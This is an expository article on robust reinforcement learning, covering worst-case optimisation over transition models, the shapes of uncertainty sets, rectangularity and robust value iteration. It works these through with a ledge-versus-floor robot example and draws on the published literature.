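# Robust Reinforcement Learning: Worst-Case Optimisation over Transition Models, Adversarial Training and Q-Function Smoothing

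## Training on one model and acting in another

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The agent often learns in one setting and works in another. For example, a walking robot may practise in a simulator with slightly wrong floor friction, or a hospital may derive a treatment rule from the records of past patients and apply it to new ones. Robust reinforcement learning looks for policies (rules for choosing actions) that still perform well when the world differs from the model they were trained on. Its central formulation is a worst-case problem over a set of plausible models of the world. The solution is the policy whose worst result across those models is highest.

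### The ordinary problem

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the process is in some *state* s, the agent picks an *action* a and collects a *reward* r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′. The *transition model* P, which many authors call the dynamics or the transition kernel, gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward received t steps from now by γᵗ, so that earlier rewards count for more and the total stays finite even if the process never ends. A *policy* π gives the action to take in each state, or a probability for each action in that state.

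Most of what follows uses one small example. At each step, a robot in a start state chooses to work by a ledge or on the floor. Working by the ledge earns a reward of 1, after which the robot returns to the start state with probability 0.9 and otherwise falls permanently and earns nothing more. Working on the floor earns 0.4 and always returns the robot to the start state. The discount factor is 0.9.

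The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards. It obeys the Bellman equation, in which the value of a state equals the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state:

V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

If the robot always works by the ledge, V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, because its value after a fall is zero. This gives V = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. If it always works by the floor, V = 0.4 + 0.9 × V, which gives V = 4, so working by the ledge has the higher value.

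The *Q function* Q(s, a), or critic, is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Under the ledge policy, taking one step by the floor and then returning to the ledge for good is worth 0.4 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.14, a little less than 5.26, so the robot gains nothing by deviating. An optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q in every state, and many learning algorithms estimate Q and adjust the policy towards actions with high estimated values. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that when the transition model is known and there are finitely many states and actions, there is a policy that needs neither memory nor randomness and is optimal from every starting state.

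### Where the model comes from

The robot's calculation depends entirely on the 0.9. An agent can learn *online*, acting in an environment while it learns and observing the results, or *offline*, from a fixed dataset of recorded steps, with no chance to try actions missing from the data. Older papers sometimes use these terms differently. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Morimoto and Doya, uses "off-line learning" to mean training in a simulator, which is online learning by the definition here. In both cases, training relies on a single transition model, called the *nominal model*. For a simulator, this is the transition rule programmed into it. For a dataset, it is the pattern of transition frequencies in the records, whether or not the algorithm represents them explicitly.

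The model can be wrong by chance when it is estimated from a small sample. Suppose the designers watched twenty steps by the ledge and saw eighteen end safely. They would estimate the probability of a safe step as 0.9, but if the true probability were 0.8, they would still see eighteen or more safe steps about one time in five. Simulators can also be wrong because they leave things out. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Moos, Hansel and colleagues (2022), describes the resulting "sim-to-real gap", a significant drop in performance when a policy moves from the simulator to the machine. Designers still train in simulators because trials on real hardware are expensive. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Si and colleagues (2025), also describes environments that shift after training and hidden factors that the simulator does not capture,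 which can make the real process non-Markovian.

Small errors of this kind can have large effects. If the true probability of staying in play is 0.8, the ledge is worth 1/(1 − 0.72) = 3.57. The probability has fallen by a ninth and the value by almost a third, because the robot must survive each step to earn anything at the next. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui) both start from the observation that optimal policies are often quite sensitive to the transition probabilities, while the usual practice at the time was to estimate those probabilities and then ignore the error.

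### The max-min objective

The robust approach replaces the single nominal model with an *uncertainty set* U, which contains every transition model the policy must be prepared for. How to draw up such a set is a question in its own right. For the robot, let U contain every model in which the chance of staying in play by the ledge is at least 0.8, with all else as before. An MDP whose transition model is known only to lie in such a set is a *robust MDP*, and the objective is

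max over π of min over P in U of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the expectation assumes that the agent follows π in a world that follows P.

The formula describes a two-player game. The agent chooses a policy, whose actions may in general depend on everything observed so far. The opponent, called the *adversary* or "nature" in the literature, chooses a transition model from U to make the return as low as possible. The order of play matters, and in Iyengar's account the adversary sees the policy before picking the worst model for it. The inner minimum is a lower bound on the policy's return that holds for every model in U, whether or not a real opponent exists.

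Nilim and El Ghaoui distinguish a version in which nature picks the transition probabilities once from one in which it can pick new ones at every step. The first version suits a world that is fixed but unknown, and makes it easier to derive the set of possible transition probabilities from data. The second gives nature more power but makes the finite-horizon problem much easier to solve. For discounted problems with no final step, the two versions have the same value with the kind of set Nilim and El Ghaoui use.

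If the robot takes the ledge, the worst case is p = 0.8 and its return is 3.57. If it takes the floor, its return is 4 whatever the value of p, so the floor is the max-min choice. Mixing does not help, since any policy that takes the ledge some fixed fraction of the time has a worst case below 4. The two policies are equal when 1/(1 − 0.9p) = 4, at p = 5/6, and the ledge is better above that. A modest change in the set can therefore reverse the choice. If the designers had ruled out values below 0.84, the robust policy would have been the ledge.

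Moving to the floor loses 1.26 if the nominal model is right and gains 0.43 if the worst model is right. Someone who thought 0.9 and 0.8 equally likely and wanted the best average would stay with the ledge, which averages 4.42. Max-min is designed not to use such beliefs, and Moos and colleagues repeat the standard complaint that this makes worst-case solutions too conservative. Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the choice of set, because a weak adversary leaves the agent unprepared for changes it will meet, while an overly strong one makes it prepare for changes that will not happen.

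In exchange, the designers get a guarantee. If they construct U from data by a method that captures the true transition model with probability at least 95%, then the max-min policy achieves at least its computed worst-case return in the real world with probability at least 95%. Proving this is an exercise in Grand-Clément's notes. The guarantee does not apply if the true model lies outside U.

### Three kinds of mismatch

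The minimum in the formula runs over transition models and over nothing else. Yet an agent can fail after training for reasons that have little to do with them, and "robust" in the title of a paper may refer to any of these:

- **Changed dynamics.** The same action in the same state leads to different next states, or to the same ones with different probabilities. The ledge is icier than the simulator assumed, or the robot carries a heavier load.
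- **Perturbed observations.** The world behaves as in training, but the policy receives a false picture of it. Glare on the camera makes a step near the edge look like a step in the middle of the room.
- **Delayed or altered actions.** The policy sees correctly and chooses as it should, but the motors carry out the command several steps late, or carry out a somewhat different command.

Taken literally, max-min over transition models describes only changed dynamics, and a policy can be robust to noisy observations and delayed actions without being robust to those. For example, a policy that always has the robot work by the ledge ignores its sensors and issues the same command at every step, so camera errors and delays don't affect it, but it fails when the ledge is icy. Conversely, a robot with a perfect model of its own wheels can still drive over the edge because of a camera error.

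Moos and colleagues sort the field similarly, but into four categories instead of three. Two of these concern the dynamics, with one covering methods that vary the transition probabilities and the other covering methods that apply external forces to the system. The remaining two cover methods that corrupt the agent's actions and methods that distort its perception.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. If a motor sometimes executes the wrong command, we can include the error in the transition model and expected reward for the command the policy gave, and max-min then applies. A delay cannot be handled this way, because the next state depends on an action chosen some steps earlier, while P(s′ | s, a) includes only the current one. The usual solution is to include the pending commands in the state.

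Observation errors call for a different formula because they disturb the policy's input while the true state evolves as before. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) studies this setting, altering only what the policy observes. A later paper on the same problem, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), warns readers not to confuse its notion of robustness with that of robust MDPs. The warning is fair, since both literatures refer to adversaries and worst cases.

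### Origins

MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities are older than most of reinforcement learning. Grand-Clément dates robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, who confined the transition probabilities to a polytope, a region bounded by linear inequalities. Iyengar criticised this and similar work up to 2001 because it did not explain how to construct the polytope, and because solving the robust problem took at least an order of magnitude more computation than solving the ordinary one. Meanwhile, researchers who verify computer systems mathematically had developed a closely related model, the interval Markov chain, in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper bound. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues list it as one of the precursors of robust MDPs.

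Robust reinforcement learning also has roots in H-infinity control, which control engineers developed from the 1980s. This method treats the error in a model as a disturbance fed into the system and designs the controller so that even the worst disturbance has little effect on the output. By the small-gain theorem, if the controlled system never amplifies a disturbance by more than a factor g, it stays stable under any stable modelling error whose own amplification is below 1/g. An engineer who can bound the size of the error therefore does not need to know its exact form.

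Morimoto and Doya applied this idea to reinforcement learning in 2000, in the paper that gave the field its name. They trained an "actor", which chooses the control input, against a "disturber", which chooses a disturbing input. The disturber is trained to lower the actor's return, but the return includes a bonus that grows with the square of the disturbance, which discourages large disturbances. A robust MDP instead restricts the adversary to a fixed set. If Morimoto and Doya's bonus is too small, the problem has no solution.

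They tested the method on the task of swinging up and balancing a pendulum. In a simplified linear version, the learned controller came close to the one derived analytically from H-infinity theory. In the full version, they trained a robust and a standard controller on a pendulum of 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01, then ran both on one of 3 kg with a coefficient of 0.3. The robust controller swung the heavier pendulum up and the standard one could not, although the standard controller had needed fewer swings on the original pendulum. The comparison covers only one altered pendulum in simulation, and only its dynamics were changed, but as with the ledge and the floor, the robust controller did worse on the nominal model and better away from it.

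A year later, Bagnell, Ng and Schneider's *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001) connected the two roots in a framework that covered both minimax and H-infinity control, and listed reinforcement learning among its applications. The theory took its present form in two 2005 journal articles, the published version of Iyengar's *Robust dynamic programming* and Nilim and El Ghaoui's *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. Both papers answer the old complaints about the polytope. They derive the uncertainty set from the statistical confidence region around the estimated probabilities, and they show that the Bellman equation still holds when it includes a worst-case step. Nilim and El Ghaoui formulate the problem as minimising the highest cost, and concluded that this robustness comes at "practically no extra computing cost".

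The equation holds only under a condition called rectangularity, which means that the choice of worst-case probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. Wang and colleagues credit both papers with introducing it. In a 2004 revision of the preprint, Iyengar conceded that Nilim and El Ghaoui had obtained the computational results on confidence regions first, but maintained that they had not recognised the importance of rectangularity and so had not justified their recursion.

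## How the set of transition models is drawn up

In the ledge example, the designers excluded every model in which the chance of staying in play is below 0.8. More often, designers start from the nominal model and admit every model within a chosen radius of it. They then have to decide how to measure the distance, how large to make the radius, and whether the adversary may pick its worst case separately in each state. The last decision largely determines whether anyone can compute the answer.

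### Balls around the nominal model

For a given state and action, the nominal model gives each next state s′ a probability p̂(s′). The adversary replaces this list, or *row*, of probabilities with another, p(s′), and the table gives the usual limits on the replacement. For each limit, the third column gives the radius ρ at which the adversary can lower the probability of a safe step on the ledge from its nominal value of 0.9 to 0.8.

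| Set | Condition on p | Radius that lets the ledge fall to 0.8 | Can p include next states with p̂ = 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | l(s′) ≤ p(s′) ≤ u(s′) for each s′ | limits of 0.8 (safe) and 0.2 (fall) | Yes, where u(s′) > 0 |
| Total variation | Σ max(0, p̂(s′) − p(s′)) ≤ ρ | 0.10 | Yes |
| Chi-square | Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′) ≤ ρ | 0.11 | No |
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′) / p̂(s′)) ≤ ρ | 0.044 | No |
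| Wasserstein | least average distance that probability must travel to turn p̂ into p is at most ρ | 0.1 × the distance between the two next states | Yes, nearby ones cheaply |
| Contamination | p = (1 − ρ)p̂ + ρq, for any distribution q | 0.11 | Yes |

A total variation ball of radius ρ lets the adversary move up to ρ of probability from any next states to any others. In a contamination set, the next state follows the nominal model with probability 1 − ρ and an arbitrary distribution with probability ρ. The chi-square and KL distances penalise change relative to the nominal probability. For example, adding 0.1 to the probability of a fall uses about nine times as much chi-square radius if the nominal probability was 0.01 as if it was 0.1. The Wasserstein distance also needs a distance between states, so shifting a robot's landing point across the room uses much more of the radius than shifting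 it by a centimetre.

These differences can change which policy is chosen. Under the nominal model, the robot always returns to the start state when it takes the floor. If the designers put a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around each row, the adversary can make the robot fall one time in ten on the floor too, which cuts the floor's value from 4 to 0.4/(1 − 0.81) = 2.11. The ledge has a worst-case value of 3.57, so it becomes the max-min choice. With KL balls of radius 0.044, the ledge has the same worst case, but the floor keeps its value of 4 and is chosen instead. The KL distance is infinite if any probability is put on a next state with p̂ = 0, so the adversary cannot add falls where the nominal model has none.

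Barring the adversary from transitions with zero estimated probability is right if those transitions are physically impossible, as falling from the floor might be. But if the zero comes from twenty recorded floor steps without a fall, the ban may be wrong, because a true fall probability of 0.1 would produce the same record about one time in eight. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence, to Σ p̂ ln(p̂/p), lifts the ban, and this version follows from the likelihood of the data. With the original order, a KL ball is also useless around a deterministic simulator, which gives a single next state probability 1, because the ball then contains only that distribution, whatever its radius. A Wasserstein ball still includes distributions that give some probability to neighbouring states.

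### Sets indexed by physical parameters

Engineers often know which quantities in a simulator are doubtful. They can then define the set as

U = { P_θ : θ in Θ },

where θ might be a mass and a friction coefficient, Θ the range of values they consider possible, and P_θ the simulator run with those values. Morimoto and Doya's heavier pendulum differed from the training one in exactly this way.

Every model in a parameter set, which is built by varying simulator parameters such as mass, obeys the simulator's equations, so the adversary cannot choose physically absurd transitions. The set also excludes any effect that the equations omit, such as a loose joint. A ball around the nominal model may cover the loose joint, but it also admits many transitions that no machine would produce. The parameter set also links the transition probabilities across states, because the same value of the mass applies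 in every state.

### Choosing the radius

Designers who have data can set the radius from a confidence interval. In the earlier example, they watched 20 steps by the ledge and saw 18 end safely, so the exact one-sided 95% lower limit for the chance of a safe step is 0.72. At that value the ledge is worth about 2.8, and the robust policy takes the floor. If they had seen 180 safe steps out of 200, the limit would be about 0.86 and the ledge would be worth about 4.4 in the worst case, so the robust policy would take the ledge. For a row with k possible next states and n observations, a common large-sample rule sets the radius of the likelihood version of the KL ball to a quantile of the chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 2n. With two outcomes, 20 observations and 95% confidence, the radius is 3.84/40 = 0.096.

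A problem with ten states and two actions has twenty rows, and the set must capture all of them at once. The simplest way to be 95% sure that it does is to require 99.75% confidence for each row. With the same twenty observations, the lower limit for the ledge then drops from 0.72 to 0.59.

If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the max-min guarantee holds with at least that probability, and the actual probability can be much higher. For example, the floor policy earns 4 whatever the ledge is like, so its guarantee holds even if the set is wrong about the ledge. Requiring the set to contain the whole true model is therefore often stricter than necessary.

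When the radius comes from engineering tolerances instead, the guarantee holds if the true mass and friction lie in the stated ranges and the simulator's equations are correct. It doesn't come with a probability.

### Rectangularity

An uncertainty set U is *sa-rectangular* if the adversary can choose the row for each state-action pair independently, so that U is the Cartesian product of sets U(s, a). It is *s-rectangular* if the adversary can choose independently across states but may face a joint limit on the rows of different actions in the same state, so that U is a product of sets U(s). A set is s-rectangular exactly when, for any two models in it, every hybrid that follows one model in some states and the other elsewhere is also in the set. Separate balls around each row meet this condition. A set indexed by an unknown mass generally does not, because the hybrid would be a robot that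 is heavy in some states and light in others.

Under sa-rectangularity, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state. Under s-rectangularity, the agent may need to randomise, and the set must also be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Grand-Clément shows why with a small example. From a start state, the agent goes left or right. One direction leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with no reward, and both states lead back to the start. The agent knows that one of two models is true, one in which left leads to the good state and one in which right does.

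The best *stationary* policy, which uses the same probabilities at every visit, tosses a fair coin each time. With discount factor g, always reaching the good state would be worth g/(1 − g²), so this policy earns half of that, or 2.37 at g = 0.9. A policy with memory can toss the coin once, see which state it reaches, and from then on choose the action that leads to the good state. It earns g(1/2 + g²/(1 − g²)), or 4.29 at the same g.

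This set is s-rectangular, because only the start state is uncertain, but it is not convex. If it also contained the average of the two models, in which each direction is good half the time, the adversary could choose that one. The agent would then have nothing to learn and would earn 2.37 whatever it did.

Dropping s-rectangularity itself creates a different problem, because the best policy can then depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one unknown number p between 0 and 1 affects two states, A and B, and only the first action counts. In A, the better action gives an average reward of 1 − p. In B, the agent can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and get 2p − 1 on average. An agent that starts in B should decline, since the bet averages −1 if p = 0. If the agent is equally likely to start in A or B, always declining the bet gives an average reward of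 (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. Accepting it half the time gives an average of 1/4 whatever p is, because a higher p raises the reward from the bet and lowers the reward in A.

The right action in B therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in A. No policy is best from every starting distribution. The Bellman equation gives each state a single value regardless of how the process began, so it cannot describe the solution. An adversary that could choose p separately in each state would set it to 1 in A and 0 in B, and the agent would get 0.

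In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) proved that s-rectangular and sa-rectangular sets are the only ones for which dynamic programming equations work for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Goh and colleagues, turns a puzzle into a robust MDP. Given a network of n towns and one-way roads, the puzzle is to decide whether a tour can visit every town exactly once and return home. The towns are the states, with a reward of 1 at home and 0 elsewhere. The traveller has no choices to make. The adversary chooses the probability of taking each road, but the probabilities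 of the roads into each town must also sum to 1, which links the choices it makes in different states. It lowers the return by keeping the traveller away from home as long as possible. The lowest possible return is 1/(1 − γⁿ), which the adversary can reach only if the tour exists, so anyone who could compute the worst case quickly could also solve the puzzle quickly.

### A fixed model or a changing one

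Nilim and El Ghaoui consider two versions of nature, one that keeps its model and one that can change it at every step. Both give the same value if the set is compact (bounded and including its boundary) and sa-rectangular, or compact, convex and s-rectangular. Once the agent commits to a stationary policy, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose actions are the available rows, and an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that never changes. The distinction matters for other sets, and Grand-Clément works through several cases.

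In the left-right example, the best return depends on when the adversary chooses between the two models. If it can switch models at each visit, the agent's memory becomes useless and the best return falls from 4.29 to 2.37. If it can also see which way the agent turns before choosing, it makes that way the bad one every time, and the return is 0.

An adversary that can change the transition model between steps can also lower the return of a policy that has nothing to learn. For example, suppose a process has two states and earns a reward of 1 for each step on which it stays where it is. One model sends the process to the first state from anywhere, and another sends it to the second. The set contains both models and all their mixtures. An adversary that alternates between the two models can move the process to the other state at every step, which keeps the return at 0. If the adversary must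 use the same mixture at every step, the lowest return it can force is about 4.99 at a discount factor of 0.9.

When the adversary can change its choice after seeing the current state, links between states no longer affect the worst case. Grand-Clément shows that, for a stationary policy, any compact set then has the same worst case as its *rectangular extension*, the smallest rectangular set that contains it. Designers who represent a robot's unknown load with a separate ball around each row are in effect preparing for a load that changes as the robot moves.

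### Are rectangular sets too pessimistic?

The main complaint against rectangular sets is that they let the adversary choose the worst case for each state independently. For example, it can make the robot heavy on the climb and light on the descent. If the rows of the transition matrix are estimated from separate samples, the estimates are also unlikely to all err in the most harmful direction at once. The max-min value over a rectangular extension is still a valid lower bound on the value over the original set, because the extension contains that set. However, the policy may give up return to guard against combinations that cannot occur.

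One response is to model what the states have in common. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, studied sets in which every row is a mixture of r shared distributions, called factors:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s, a) wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ(s, a) are fixed and known. The adversary chooses each factor wᵢ from that factor's own set, independently of the other factors, which makes the set of transition models *r-rectangular*. Changing one factor changes every row in which it has nonzero weight. In medicine, for example, a patient's genetics may affect the transitions out of every health state.

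They compared this set with an s-rectangular set on two small problems. Both sets are *budgeted*, meaning that each probability may move by at most τ and the total movement is also capped. For a factor over S next states, the cap is √S × τ. The reasoning is that independent errors rarely all reach their maximum together.

In the healthcare problem, a doctor chooses among three drug doses for a patient who is in one of five states of health or dead. The table gives returns at τ = 0.09, scaled so that the nominal policy has a return of 100 on the nominal model. The last column is based on 10,000 random models in which every probability lay within τ of its nominal value.

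| Policy | Nominal model | Worst case, factor set | Worst case, s-rectangular set | Mean over random models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 | 35.63 | 31.51 | not reported |
| Robust for factor set | 92.92 | 36.56 | not reported | 73.77 |
| Robust for s-rectangular set | 89.56 | not reported | 38.69 | 64.94 |

Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is the less conservative model, because its policy does better than the s-rectangular policy on the nominal model and clearly better on the random ones. But the factor set is not a subset of the s-rectangular set, and each robust policy is tested only against the worst case in its own set, so the two worst-case columns are not comparable. Both policies are tested on the random models, but those results measure average performance, which neither policy maximises. The factor policy also adds very little protection. It loses 7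 points on the nominal model and improves its worst case by less than 1, while the s-rectangular policy loses about 10 and improves its own by about 7.

Their other problem, deciding when to repair a deteriorating machine, gives even weaker support for robustness. The factor policy was identical to the nominal policy at every τ they tried, so a policy computed without regard to uncertainty would have had the same lead over the s-rectangular policy on random models (97.6 against 95.8 at τ = 0.09). The s-rectangular policy was also randomised in every run, which they note can make a policy hard to interpret and put into practice.

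A later theoretical result further weakens the argument for factor sets. The algorithm for solving them requires that rewards do not depend on the next state. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that under this condition, every stationary policy has the same worst case over a factor set as over its rectangular extension. The worst case puts each factor's probability on next states of low value, and these states are the same in every row where the factor appears, so linking the rows never forces a compromise between them. The link did force a compromise in the example with A and B, because rewards there depended on the next state and a high p hurt the agent in one state and helped it in the other. The gap between the two sets in the healthcare results must therefore come from their size and shape, and a suitably chosen rectangular set would have given the same worst cases as the factor set.

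Budgets over time change the problem more. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, the adversary may depart from the nominal model at most k times along a trajectory. Suppose each departure lowers the chance of a safe step by the ledge from 0.9 to 0.8 for one step. With one departure allowed, the ledge is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 5.26 = 4.79 in the worst case, and with four it is worth 4.03, still above the floor's 4. The robot should move to the floor only when the adversary has at least five departures left. The problem remains solvable because the state can include the number of departures used so far. This assumes that the agent can tell when a departure has occurred, but Grand-Clément points out that it usually cannot tell from the next state alone. For example, a robot that gets back safely cannot know whether its chance of doing so was 0.9 or 0.8.

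### Softer objectives

Another response is to keep the set and change the objective. Write R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π under model P.

A *percentile* objective needs a probability distribution over models. It selects the policy with the highest y such that the return R(π, P) is at least y with probability at least, say, 95%. Goyal and Grand-Clement credit Delage and Mannor with developing this approach in 2010. If the designers believe there is a 97% chance that the ledge is safe with probability 0.9 and a 3% chance that it is safe with probability only 0.8, the ledge's value under this objective is 5.26 and the ledge is chosen, while max-min over the two models chooses the floor. The drawback is that the remaining 3% has no influence on the choice, however bad it is. Max-min over a set that holds 95% of the probability gives a lower bound on the best percentile value, usually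 a conservative one.

An *average* objective maximises the expected value of R(π, P) over the same kind of distribution. Grand-Clément reports that this is NP-hard even for two equally likely models, since a good policy has to identify the model while acting. The problem becomes easy if nature draws a new model independently at every step, because then only the mean transition probabilities matter. The two versions can also give different values. With 0.9 and 0.8 equally likely, the ledge is worth 4.42 if nature draws once and 4.26 if it draws at every step.

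A *distributionally robust* MDP combines the two ideas. An adversary chooses a distribution, and the transition model is drawn from it. If a new model is drawn at each step and the adversary can choose separately for each state, this problem too depends only on the means of the distributions. Grand-Clément shows that it is then equivalent to an ordinary robust MDP whose uncertainty set consists of those means, provided that set is compact and convex.

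*Minimax regret* compares the policy with what the agent could have earned had it known the model:

min over π of max over P in U of [ max over π′ of R(π′, P) − R(π, P) ].

For the robot, the largest regret is 0.43 for the ledge and 1.26 for the floor. An agent choosing between these two policies by regret would therefore work by the ledge, whereas max-min over the same set selects the floor. Regret does not penalise a policy for doing badly in models where every policy does badly, and it requires no distribution over models. It is harder to compute, even when the set is rectangular, because the adversary must pick a model that is both bad for the agent's policy and good for the best alternative, and it cannot make that trade-off separately in each state.

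## Computing the worst-case policy when the models are known

Designers who can write down the limits on every row of an sa-rectangular uncertainty set must still find a maximum over all policies of a minimum over all models in the set, and there are usually infinitely many of both. Rectangularity lets them split the problem into small ones, one for each state and action, and solve those repeatedly.

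### The robust Bellman update

The ordinary Bellman update replaces the value of a state with the best available sum of reward now and discounted expected value next. The *robust Bellman update* uses the lowest expected next value that the set allows:

V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ].

*Robust value iteration* applies this update to every state in repeated sweeps. It converges because the update is a *contraction*, meaning it brings any two value functions closer together. Suppose two functions V and W differ by at most d in any state. Under any row p, their expected next values also differ by at most d, because p only averages the differences. Their minima over rows differ by at most d too. Under the row that is worst for W, the expected value of V is at most d higher than that of W, so the minimum for V is at most d above the minimum for W,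 and the same argument works with V and W swapped. Discounting reduces the bound to γd, and taking the best action cannot increase it. The sweeps therefore converge from any starting guess to the same function V*, the only one that the update leaves unchanged, and each sweep multiplies the error by at most γ.

This argument does not use rectangularity. Grand-Clément points out that the update converges for any compact set, but that its limit need not be the max-min value. In the earlier example with states A and B and one shared unknown p, the update gives a value of 0, although the agent can guarantee 1/4.

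For sa-rectangular sets, the limit V* is the optimal worst-case value. Suppose the agent takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum at V*, and let P* be the model made up of the minimising rows. Whatever rows the adversary plays, the expected sum of the current reward and the discounted V* of the next state is at least V*(s), so the agent earns at least V*(s) from every state s. If the adversary plays P*, this expected sum is at most V*(s) for every action, so no policy can earn more, even with memory and randomness. The agent's policy is therefore optimal from every starting state, and it always takes the same action in the same state. The sets U(s, a) need not be convex.

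### Finding the worst row

How much a sweep costs depends on the inner minimum. With a total variation ball, the adversary does the most damage by taking probability from the best next states and giving it to the worst. Suppose there are four possible next states and the radius ρ is 0.2:

| Value of next state | 10 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal probability | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
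| Worst-case probability | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The adversary first moves the entire 0.1 probability of the state worth 10 to the state worth 0, then moves another 0.1 there from the state worth 6. This lowers the expected next value from 4.9 to 3.3. All rows use the same value function, so an algorithm can sort the states once per sweep and then make one pass through each row's next states, which it would also need to compute an ordinary expectation.

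If each probability may change by at most δ (an L∞ ball), the adversary can add only δ to the worst next state before it must move to the second worst. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, sort the next states by value and place a pointer at each end of the list. Their method shifts probability from the better state to the worse one until one of them reaches its limit, then moves that state's pointer inwards. With n next states, this takes on the order of n log n operations, compared with n^3.5 × L for a general linear programming solver, where L is the number of bits in the input.

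A KL ball needs a different approach, because the penalty for moving probability depends on how much has already moved. The usual method puts a price λ on each unit of KL distance. For a fixed λ, the adversary's best row has a closed form,

p(s′) proportional to p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ),

which shifts weight towards low-value states. Substituting this row back leaves a problem in one variable:

min over p of Σ p(s′) V(s′) = max over λ > 0 of [ −λ ln Σ p̂(s′) exp(−V(s′)/λ) − λρ ].

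For the ledge, let ρ = 0.0444 and suppose the start state is worth 4 and a fallen robot 0. The maximum is at λ = 4.93, where the formula gives 3.2. Since 3.2 = 0.8 × 4, the adversary has lowered the chance of a safe step from 0.9 to 0.8, as expected for this radius. The bracketed expression is concave in λ, so a line search finds the maximum, and each trial value of λ takes one pass through the row. The answer is approximate, unlike the one for total variation. If every inner minimum is off by at most e, the final values are off by at most γe/(1 − γ), or 9e at a discount factor of 0.9.

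*Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Derman and colleagues, 2023) uses a shortcut for balls defined by a norm, where the robust update equals the ordinary update minus a penalty proportional to the radius and to the spread of the values. For total variation, the penalty is γρ × (highest value − lowest value). This is exact in the ledge example. In the four-state example, it gives an expected next value of 4.9 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.9, which is below the true minimum of 3.3 because the formula subtracts a probability of 0.2 from a state that had only 0.1. Kumar and colleagues accept such negative probabilities for speed, and acknowledge that the enlarged set may contain absurd models and make the policy too cautious.

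### Robust value iteration on the ledge

Put a total variation ball of radius 0.1 around the ledge row and leave the floor row certain. A fallen robot is worth nothing, so the only value to compute is that of the start state, and the update becomes

V ← max(1 + 0.72V, 0.4 + 0.9V).

| Sweep | V before | Ledge | Floor | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | ledge |
| 2 | 1 | 1.72 | 1.30 | ledge |
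| 3 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.95 | ledge |
| 9 | 3.314 | 3.386 | 3.382 | ledge |
| 10 | 3.386 | 3.438 | 3.447 | floor |
| 11 | 3.447 | 3.482 | 3.502 | floor |
| limit | 4 | 3.88 | 4 | floor |

The two actions tie at V = 0.6/0.18 = 3.33. The value passes 3.33 in the ninth sweep, so the greedy choice switches in the tenth. Because the values start at zero, the value after n sweeps is the best worst-case return over n steps. The ledge is the greedy choice in the early sweeps because a robot with few steps left has little to lose from a fall. With nine or fewer steps left, it should work by the ledge even in the worst case.

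The policy is optimal from the tenth sweep on, but the value is still 0.55 too low at that point and does not come within 0.01 of 4 until sweep 49. When the limit is unknown, designers can use a test from Grand-Clément. If another sweep would change no value by more than (1 − γ)e, the current values are within e of V*. The greedy policy for those values then loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) in the worst case, which is 18e here. This bound is very loose in the example, where it allows a loss of about 11 at the sweep where the policy becomes optimal.

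### When the agent has to randomise

Under s-rectangularity, a single choice by the adversary can affect several actions in the same state. In a small example from Suilen and colleagues, an agent chooses once between actions a and b. Action a leads to a reward of 50 with probability x and 100 otherwise, and action b leads to 100 with probability x and 50 otherwise. The adversary can set x anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If the agent commits to a, the adversary picks x = 0.9 and the expected reward is 55. If it commits to b, the adversary picks x = 0.1 and the expected reward is again 55. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin has an expected reward of 75 whatever x is, because any change in x that lowers the expected reward of one action raises that of the other by the same amount.

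The coin helps only if the adversary has to choose x before seeing how it lands. If the adversary sees the action first, it can pick a separate x for each action, so the set is in effect sa-rectangular and the value drops to 55. Suilen and colleagues note that papers on s-rectangular sets often don't state the assumption that the adversary chooses without seeing the action.

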